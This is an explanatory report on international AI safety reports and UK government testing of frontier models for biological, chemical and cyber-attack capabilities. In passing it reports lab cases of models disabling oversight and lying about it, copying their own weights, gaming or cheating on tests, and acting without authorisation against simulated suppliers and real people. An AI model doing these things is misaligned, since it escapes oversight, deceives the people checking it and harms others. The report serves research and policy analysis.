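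Three companies reached similar decisions within one year, but their findings are not fully independent, since the companies rely on similar tests and face the same legal limits on what they can try. The report's strongest evidence, the trial with unsafeguarded models, also comes from a developer. The report cites the same document for this trial as for Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4. It says that larger studies must confirm the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped to fund one such study, but its results were not yet out when the report was written.

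### What current systems lack for loss of control

The second report's executive summary says of loss of control that "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Bengio and colleagues add that systems are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The reassurance is limited because their definition of these risks is demanding. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. A model that broke out of a test environment would not count if its developer shut it down the next day. The definition also excludes a gradual loss of control in which people come to depend on AI for important decisions, which they treat as a separate problem.

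The International AI Safety Report names three conditions for a loss of control: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The sentence in the summary covers only the first condition, so it does not imply that today's systems are well-behaved or that people deploy them carefully.

According to the chapter, agents consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of what they had done and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could not reliably copy themselves to other computers without help, partly because they failed the identity checks needed to rent computing power. They also did not combine the relevant skills over long periods in real settings, which a loss of control would require.

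In laboratories, however, researchers had seen simple versions of the behaviour. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model given the chance copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. In most such experiments, the models failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them. The instructions and settings were also artificial, so the experiments were better evidence of what models could do than of what they tend to do in ordinary use.

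The summary's sentence deserves less weight than its unqualified wording suggests, partly because nobody has defined the level that systems are supposed to fall short of. The report lists seven relevant abilities, including deception, persuasion and self-replication, but states that experts disagree about which combination would be enough. Its conclusion is still reasonable if the systems are far below any plausible level, and the report describes the gap in self-replication as large. The conclusion will become harder to defend as the gap narrows.

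The second reason is that tests may miss the abilities in question. All three full texts contain a warning about testing, but the explanation has changed:

- In the interim report, the writers warned that tests often miss hazards because systems may behave differently with other users or in other circumstances.
- The January 2025 report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a similar warning. As *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* quotes it, tests mislead "because test conditions differ from the real world".
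- In the second report, the writers add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests, so that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

The claim that current systems lack the capabilities rests largely on tests, so this last point weakens it but does not refute it. A model would need considerable skill to hide all the relevant abilities from every tester, and the models also fail at long tasks in everyday use.

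The International AI Safety Report became slightly less reassuring between 2024 and 2026, although its main conclusion stayed the same. The 2024 edition called the risk from existing systems apparently "negligible" and reported a broad consensus. The 2026 edition said that current systems do not pose "immediate" risks, and that policymakers may need to start preparing well in advance. Neither edition had a measurement of the risk, so the difference is one of emphasis, though it fits the new laboratory evidence. At the launch of the second report, Bengio said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

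### How the report handles disagreement

Members of the advisory panel can put their disagreements with the text on record. For the interim report, Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach a consensus, sent the panel a nearly final draft, and offered to print any remaining objections. The only objections printed came from Seoighe. He asked for more on regulation and rights, found the tone "excessively negative", and worried that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did.

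The reports cover disagreements among researchers at large in the main text, usually by saying that "some experts" believe one thing and "others" another. On loss of control, the second report says that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. This explanation is useful because it identifies what evidence might change people's minds.

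But readers can't tell from this how many experts hold each view, since "some" could mean half the field or a handful of people. The 2024 edition was more specific about jobs, describing the prospect of a dramatic fall in the demand for human labour as "relatively fringe" among economists. It gave no such guidance on loss of control, calling the likelihood "highly contentious" and cautioning that scientists' opinions cannot replace research.

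The second International AI Safety Report takes a new approach to disagreement about the pace of progress. It uses four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. These make it easier for governments to plan for the uncertainty, since they can consider what they would need in each case, but they don't show which outcome most experts expect.

### Does consensus dilute the conclusions?

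A report that dozens of experts must accept may leave out points that some of them dispute. There is some evidence of this in the second report. Its executive summary omits the chapter's most direct evidence, the trial in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with weapons-related tasks, and relies instead on the weaker point that developers could not rule out such help.

However, the trial may have been left out because a developer ran it and nobody had confirmed the result. The summary also errs in the opposite direction, as with the 77% figure, and the only dissent in the interim report was that the text was too gloomy. Consensus may weaken the conclusions, but it does not do so consistently.

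The United Nations now has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first publication, the *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July 2026. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and its 40 members come from 37 countries. The report's scope is much wider than that of the second International AI Safety Report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, including human rights, the economy and child safety. Ressa said that the panel required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, as The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel found that criminals already use AI to assist in cyber attacks, that reliable methods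 for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is growing evidence that AI agents violate instructions. The February report agrees on cyber attacks, but its discussion of control leads with the capabilities that AI systems lack, whereas the UN panel stresses the lack of control methods. Biological weapons are much less prominent in the coverage of the UN report, though The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* mentions biological threats among the possible misuses. The panel plans a fuller report for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

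### Does the text lag behind the models?

The case that the report lags is stronger than the case that it is diluted. The second report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was two months old when the report appeared and nine months old by the end of August 2026.

The report's own figures give an idea of how much that matters. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with less than 10 minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase in a year. If progress merely continued at that rate, the increase over nine months would be

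3^(9/12) ≈ 2.3,

so the half-hour tasks would have become tasks of nearly 70 minutes. An official who relied on the printed figure in August would have been wrong by a factor of more than two, and by more if progress had sped up. In July the UN panel expected agents to "soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks", in dpa-AFX's summary. This was a forecast, and the panel may not have had the same reliability in mind, so the two statements are not directly comparable. But they would leave a minister with very different impressions of how much time there is to prepare.

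Some of the February edition's conclusions became outdated sooner than others. The International AI Safety Report had stated that fully autonomous cyber attacks had not occurred in the real world, and that models which misbehaved in laboratory tests usually failed in basic ways. In UK AISI's September 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated suppliers without authorisation, so the February description of clumsy misbehaviour no longer fitted the newest models, at least in simulations. The test did not contradict the conclusion about loss of control as the report defines it, because people can still regain control after an attack inside a simulation. New models also did little to settle how often AI help leads to a successful biological attack, because the evidence is slow to collect.

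In the first Key Update, Bengio accepted that the field moves too quickly for a yearly publication, because significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. The updates are meant to cover the most important developments between full editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl make the same case in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* and say the updates keep the full report's high standards.

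The International AI Safety Report also has a broader defence, based on what it calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may act too late. A careful summary of incomplete evidence is still useful to a government in that position, even if it is some months old. Officials can also learn from it which findings are likely to change.

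The updates only partly solve the problem. The first came nine months after the January 2025 report, and the second a month later, when the next full edition was less than three months away. This schedule is faster than once a year but much slower than the pace Bengio described.

More frequent updates would not remove a second delay, because the report relies on other people's studies, which take time. For example, the February 2026 report illustrates how well models could replicate themselves with a chart of UK AISI's results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. The British and American institutes were already using GPT-4o as a reference model in November 2024.

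## What have government testers concluded about chemical and biological weapons?

The International AI Safety Report relies on other people's experiments to judge the danger from chemical and biological weapons, while UK AISI runs its own. UK AISI has concluded that AI models are weakening some of the barriers that limited risky biological and chemical research to trained specialists. It has not publicly concluded that any model enables someone to make a weapon. Most of its public evidence is in the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which covers biology in much more detail than the two joint reports of 2024. The institute withheld its biology findings from those earlier reports.

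The tests roughly follow the stages of a laboratory project: knowing the subject, designing the thing to be made, writing down the steps, carrying them out, and working out why an experiment failed. UK AISI has published a good deal about the stages done on a computer and very little about the practical work.

### Knowledge and design

On the AI Security Institute's open-ended questions, biology experts averaged 38% and chemistry experts 48%. In 2022, models scored 40% below the biology experts' average, which works out to about 23%. According to the institute, models first beat the biology experts in early 2024 and the chemistry experts in the third quarter of that year. By 2025, the best models scored 60% above the biology experts' average, or about 61%, and had a smaller lead in chemistry.

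The institute's experts included people with doctorates and "equivalent professionals", such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know little about laboratory technique. A specialist in one branch of biology will also do badly on questions about another, while models are trained on text about all of them, so the model's lead comes partly from breadth. The scores also can't show whether a lack of knowledge was what stopped people from doing dangerous work.

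For the design stage, the institute tested models on plasmids, small rings of DNA common in genetic engineering. The model had to find DNA sequences in online databases and assemble them into a text file. Models can now find the sequences even when the instructions don't name them, but they still struggle to complete a whole design. For example, they put the sequences in the wrong order.

The AI Security Institute nevertheless describes AI-assisted plasmid design as "a major shift in capabilities" and says work that took weeks might now take days. Both statements can be true if the user is a specialist who can spot the mistakes. A novice might not notice them, so the time savings mainly help people who could already do the job. The result is also only a file, and turning it into DNA takes materials. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biosecurity researcher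 Steph Guerra, lists screening DNA orders among the ways to stop an attacker at that point.

### Written protocols

In UK AISI's tests, AI models first wrote feasible protocols, or step-by-step instructions for experiments, in late 2024. A model can write one of these protocols in seconds, while experts need several hours. The institute published results for three of the protocol-writing tasks, one each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. Language models marked the answers out of 10, and a score below five meant that the protocol lacked something essential and could not work.

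The institute then tested the marks by checking some of the biology protocols in a real laboratory, and reported that the protocols were feasible. This is better evidence than a mark from another language model. But the Trends Report does not say how many protocols the institute checked, how often they worked or who carried them out. Who carried them out matters because an experienced scientist can fill gaps in written instructions that a novice could not.

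A feasible protocol is therefore a long way from a completed experiment. Suppose that an experiment has ten steps and that all ten must go right (the numbers here are invented). A scientist who gets each step right 98% of the time will succeed in

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

of attempts. A novice who gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

Both are following the same protocol, which is equally feasible for both. The example leaves out second attempts, which could help the novice a lot, but only if they can work out what went wrong.

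### What do odds of 4.7 mean?

The Trends Report found that non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.8 to 7.9. Since the whole range is well above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

When the odds of success rise, the probability of success rises by a smaller factor. If half of the internet group succeeded, for example, the model group's success rate would be 82%. Multiplying the 50% rate by the increase in odds would give 235%, which is impossible. The two factors are nearly equal only when success is rare, as the first row of this table shows.

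| Success rate with the internet only (invented) | With a model, if the odds are 2.8 times as high | 4.7 times as high | 7.9 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 24% | 34% | 47% |
| 50% | 74% | 82% | 89% |

The institute did not publish either group's success rate, so readers can't tell which row is closest to the truth. The published figure fits both the first row, where more than nine in ten of the novices with a model would still fail, and the last row, where most of them would succeed. A government would worry much more about the last case.

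### Troubleshooting and practical work

Models outperform experts most at troubleshooting, which means finding out why an experiment failed. The experts averaged 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. The best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, which would be a score of about 84% if the baseline is 44%. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did.

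The institute also wrote questions that combine text with a photograph, as a novice might when asking for help from the bench. The experts scored between 42% and 64% on the three sets of questions. Until shortly before the report, models gave much worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory would have, but in mid-2025 they overtook the experts on these questions too.

The questions are hard, so a model can beat the experts and still be wrong much of the time. The tests also leave out the person who has to follow the advice. On a similar outside test in virology, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Newer models may explain some of that gap, but novices also seem to get less from a model than they could.

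UK AISI's weakest evidence is on practical work. It writes that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. A wet lab is one where people handle real chemicals and living material. The claim would be true even if only a few novices succeeded, and the report includes no results for a group without a model. Participants who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but persistent people probably both ask the model more questions and do better experiments.

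An outside check gave a less worrying result. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices for the non-profit Active Site and found that models gave no significant help. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and found that the models, which dated from mid-2025, had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The trial is therefore weak evidence about today's models, although better advice might still not get a novice through a whole experiment. The reanalysis is also a reason for caution about the troubleshooting scores, because models from the same period were outscoring experts on those written tests.

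The published results cover chemical weapons much less than biological ones. The study of novices, the plasmid test and the protocols that the institute checked in a laboratory are all about biology. For chemistry, the Trends Report has the two sets of questions and one protocol task. When the institute writes about "chemistry and biology" together, most of the evidence for the later stages comes from biology.

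### Rebuilding and restricting biological AI tools

On 26 October 2026, UK AISI published two studies of specialised biological AI tools, such as those that predict protein structures or design new molecules. Some developers withhold some information about a tool to protect its commercial value or prevent misuse.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited descriptions. The agents reproduced some of the tools to a substantial degree but had limited success with a highly complex one. The paper advises developers to be more careful about what they publish, because an agent might use a description to rebuild a tool and get around controls on who may use it.

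*ReproBAIT* also found moderate evidence that the agents remembered some of the published tools from their training data, but it could not establish how much this helped them. If it helped a lot, the agents would probably do worse on tools whose code had never been public, which are the kind these controls are meant to protect.

The second study was about filtering, in which developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI found that filtering was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but that it might not survive fine-tuning, further training by someone who has downloaded the model.

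This finding is less encouraging than the institute's earlier work on language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) addresses the problem that most safeguards in open-weight models fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute reported that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting such tampering as defences added after training. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of model, and a safeguard can be ten times as effective as a weak one and still fail against a determined attacker.

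### How far UK AISI goes

The institute's most general conclusion is that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding", which it links to a lack of robust safeguards. Risky research includes a great deal of legitimate science, and the conclusion does not specify which barriers have gone or how many remain between a novice and a weapon. The institute also tests models against the developers' own thresholds, but the Trends Report gives no results from these tests.

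Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* puts it more strongly. The headline drops the "some" and presents a process that is still under way as nearly complete. It has a basis in the institute's remark about novices in the wet lab, but the institute called those tasks "hard", not "dangerous". The British government was more cautious in October 2026, when it put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab and said that AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity", as quoted in Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

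The institute has good reason not to give a verdict. Guerra told RAND that getting information from a model is one small step on the long path to an attack, and that it is very hard to test the risk from end to end. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far biosecurity test results are from an estimate of real danger. UK AISI's results support the claim that models now help with several stages of laboratory science, but they don't measure how much more likely an attack has become.

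Guerra's team found that some open-weight models were roughly as capable as frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. The condition about safeguards is therefore less reassuring, because the situation the institute warns about already exists for those models.

The US institute's published biology results include scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 from 2024, but these cover only ordinary research skills. It has since worked with Scale AI on the 600 private chemistry questions, which are not a judgement about weapons either. The US government does have expertise in this field. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra describes how she built up the government's capacity at NIST to test AI models for national security dangers. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but it was about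 cyber attacks.

### Should the results be secret?

UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, and some of its methods, to prevent misuse. A realistic test of whether a model can help make a weapon needs realistic questions and correct answers, which together would be a partial guide to making one. Published results for named models could also help an attacker choose which to use. The institute does share its findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to its paper *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

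Because this work is secret, independent scientists cannot check whether the tasks resemble the difficult parts of making a weapon, or whether the marking is sound. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that a confident answer about AI and biological risk needs both a sound account of how the harm would come about and a robust way of testing it. It found the existing studies immature, often speculative, and in some cases not transparent enough. Government testers can't easily answer that last criticism while their work is secret, even if the work is excellent.

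Publishing the details of a test helps outsiders catch mistakes. In 2024, the two institutes reported that o1 scored 36% on the British cyber tasks. They also published the number of tasks, which shows that this score was impossible. Outsiders can't check the 4.7 figure in the same way.

Much of what is missing from the Trends Report would be of little use to an attacker. The institute could give the number of novices in each group, their success rates and the number of protocols it checked in a laboratory without describing any step of a procedure. The case for secrecy covers the tasks themselves but doesn't obviously cover these numbers. The institute has said it aims to release more of its practical results. The study of coding agents shows one way to avoid the problem. It used tools from published research and scored them with ordinary scientific measures, so it could be published as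 a full paper.

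## What have government testers concluded about cyber attacks?

UK AISI publishes its cyber results more openly than its biology results, naming the models and giving the number of attempts. It has reported on a series of new models since April 2026. That month it concluded that a leading model could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help, once it had access to them. In December it reported that two newer models had also taken over a simulated network with stronger protection. The institute has not concluded that any model can successfully attack an organisation whose security staff are watching for intruders.

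### From apprentice tasks to expert tasks

The institute's basic cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which it grades by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes a set of 70 such tasks. Of these, 18 are at non-expert level, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level (three to ten years' experience) and 8 at expert level (more than ten years).

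In its December 2025 Trends Report, the AI Security Institute said that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A model's chance of success on a particular task may be higher or lower than 50%, because a model that always solved half of the tasks and never solved the others would have the same average.

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46% on apprentice tasks in December 2024, but comparing that score with the Trends Report's results understates the later progress. The 2024 test counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, while the Trends Report averages over all attempts, which is a stricter measure.

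The Trends Report also mentions that in 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete such a task before April 2025, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. That percentage is less precise than it looks because there are so few tasks at this level.

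### How long a task can a model complete?

The institute also tracks progress through a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The method comes from METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains the procedure. The testers first determine how long each task takes a human expert. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then run the model on all the tasks and record how often it succeeds. Models tend to succeed less often on longer tasks, so the testers can fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the model's success rate is 80%.

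Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete about four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they are like those in the test. The model itself may take more or less time.

To estimate the pace of progress, the testers take the most capable models at each point in time and fit an exponential curve to their horizons. The doubling time is the number of months the curve takes to double. If it is *d* months, the horizon grows over a year by a factor of

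2^(12/*d*).

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which means growth of 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. The Trends Report had described eight months as an upper bound, so the shorter estimate was consistent with it.

Two outside estimates are closer to the second figure than to the first. UK AISI used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested AI models' cyber skills with help from ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table applies each rate to a horizon of 16 minutes.

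| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 16 minutes becomes, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 69 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 116 minutes | 14 hours |

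After two years, the difference between eight months and 4.7 months separates a task of about two hours from one that takes a long working day.

Some of the change in the estimated doubling time between November and February may come from the choice of period. The Trends Report's chart goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. Leaving out the slower early years shortens the estimate even if progress did not speed up over the winter. Lyptus Research's doubling time is also longer with an earlier start, at 9.8 months when the count begins in 2019.

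Then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out well above both trends. In May 2026, UK AISI wrote that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tests were no longer hard enough to distinguish between the two. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the testers lifted their limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When a model solves everything in a test, its horizon could be slightly longer than the longest task or many times longer.

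The institute also acknowledges that few people have attempted the longest tasks, which makes their human times uncertain, and that the trend rests on a small number of models. Leaving out any one model, however, still gives a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the token limit makes models look less capable than they are, but the cheating that UK AISI discovered in all its cyber evaluations could make them look more capable.

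UK AISI concluded overall that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling over periods "on the order of months, not years". It added that the evidence does not show how the pace will change, or what the models could do against defended real-world systems.

### "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company

The Trends Report found that models did much worse on cyber ranges than on separate tasks. The AI Security Institute published results for the first three flags in one range, and success rates were low on the second and third.

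Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and must obtain sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. Because the steps form a chain, testers can record how far a model got as well as whether it finished.

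Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. Its other seven attempts averaged only about 18 steps, not much better than Opus 4.6, so most of its improvement came from the three it finished.

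Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first range in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. This is weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is more capable, because two equally capable models would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed the institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

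Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computer systems that run industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed this test, getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. UK AISI pointed out that the failure therefore did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

By July 2026, finishing The Last Ones was no longer unusual. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had done it, with the best two succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts. The most capable American models now completed an average of 28.5 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average progress on UK AISI's chart, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

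The joint assessment also covered a public test, ExploitBench, built from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The testers tell the model about a flaw and measure how close it gets to a working attack. The most capable models reached the most severe outcome, running code of their choice, on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The test usefully complements the ranges because its flaws come from real software, but it is easier than finding a flaw because the models are told where to look.

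UK AISI has so few ranges that it treats their results as weaker evidence for comparing models than results from its larger set of short tasks. When a model gets stuck on a range, the testers also can't always tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

### A harder network, and the newest models

After the spring results, UK AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after a July test in which agents acted against real people, and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

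AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the first results from the institute's hardest range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls, and nobody deliberately left a way in. The testers' only instruction to the model was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

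OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber security. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run on the new range. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model on the older range in July, failed every time. The new range could therefore distinguish between models that were very good at the old one.

The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's time at just over five hours, which may refer to its fastest run. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time the testers used it.

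UK AISI was struck by both the result and the models' methods. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance might improve them.

However, Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the range's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The testers had also switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. Both made the network easier to attack than its designers intended. With more resources, the models may well match or exceed these results, but they could do worse against the network as designed.

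Some of the coverage claimed more than the test showed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the two OpenAI models as far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network. The institute had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so it published no direct comparison on that range. Mythos Preview's published results come from the older ranges and don't show how it would have done on Zero Energy.

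### From a simulated network to a real one

A range models only part of a company's network, and its omissions mostly favour the attacker. The two main ranges compare as follows.

| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | The builders planted one | None planted on purpose |
| Automated security software | None | Present, but with some Windows protections off |
| Staff who watch for and respond to attacks | None | None |
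| Starting point | Access to the network | Access to the network, and an unintended short cut |

In The Last Ones, a model also pays no price for actions that would set off an alarm. A calculation with invented numbers suggests how much this could matter. Suppose that each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a security team, and that the team then stops the attack. The chance of getting through all the steps unnoticed would be

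0.95³² ≈ 19%.

A model that completes 60% of its attempts on the undefended range would then succeed in about 12%. If the chance of an alert were only 1% per step, the model would succeed in about 43%. The real figure depends on the defenders, and the range has none. Even a 12% success rate could be worthwhile for a criminal who can attack a hundred similar companies at little cost.

UK AISI took these differences into account in April when it judged Mythos Preview at least "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. It wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The test had not included any, so it provided no evidence either way.

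Zero Energy filled part of that gap. In December, UK AISI concluded that the two OpenAI models "could successfully compromise a more secure network without human help". This conclusion is stronger than April's because the network had working security controls. But the test still left out defenders who notice an intruder and respond. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations use cloud services. It had no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that build up in a real company, and some of these would have helped an attacker.

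In both Zero Energy and the July joint assessment, the testers disabled the American models' safeguards. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but a company can't use the results to determine what a customer could do with the public version.

Irregular, a private testing company, had reached a more cautious finding about GPT-6 Astra in September. It concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its tests did not produce successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This need not conflict with the institute's result, since "hardened" can mean different things and the institute's test range had no human defenders. Irregular also measured evasion, the skill of avoiding security measures. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra did better at simulated network attacks and at exploiting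 flaws. If those scores are a good guide, the newest models have improved least at evasion, which they would need most against an alert security team.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he considered it a significant step up. The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". One reason is that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

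### Real attacks and the official advice

The NCSC also has evidence of what attackers are doing, which laboratory tests cannot provide. Its annual review recorded 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The NCSC had to help with 337 of them, and 80 of those were nationally significant. These figures cover all cyber attacks, so they don't measure AI's contribution. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

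Since September 2026, the NCSC has seen a significant rise in attacks that use AI agents, and some of these attacks have disrupted services or breached systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers used tools designed for testing a company's own security, often with cheap open models, and did not rely on newly discovered flaws. The centre warned that AI tools can now find weaknesses in minutes that might have gone unnoticed for years, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

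These incidents fit UK AISI's April conclusion about weakly defended networks better than its December result. The models in Zero Energy had to do original research to get in, while the real attackers mostly used weaknesses that organisations had left unfixed. The NCSC expects worse attacks, and warned in November in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. This forecast is about attackers and their targets, so UK AISI's tests alone could not support it.

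Official advice has changed less than the test results. In April, UK AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. It referred organisations to Cyber Essentials, the NCSC's scheme for basic protection, and stressed that defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems.

In December the NCSC asked for much of this again, but faster and more thoroughly. Infosecurity Magazine lists its recommendations:

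- Take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and know who is responsible for each of the others.
- Find and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.
- Monitor continuously for suspicious activity, and be able to isolate and restore a system while essential services keep running.
- Take old systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them properly.
- Use passkeys, protect administrators' accounts, test backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

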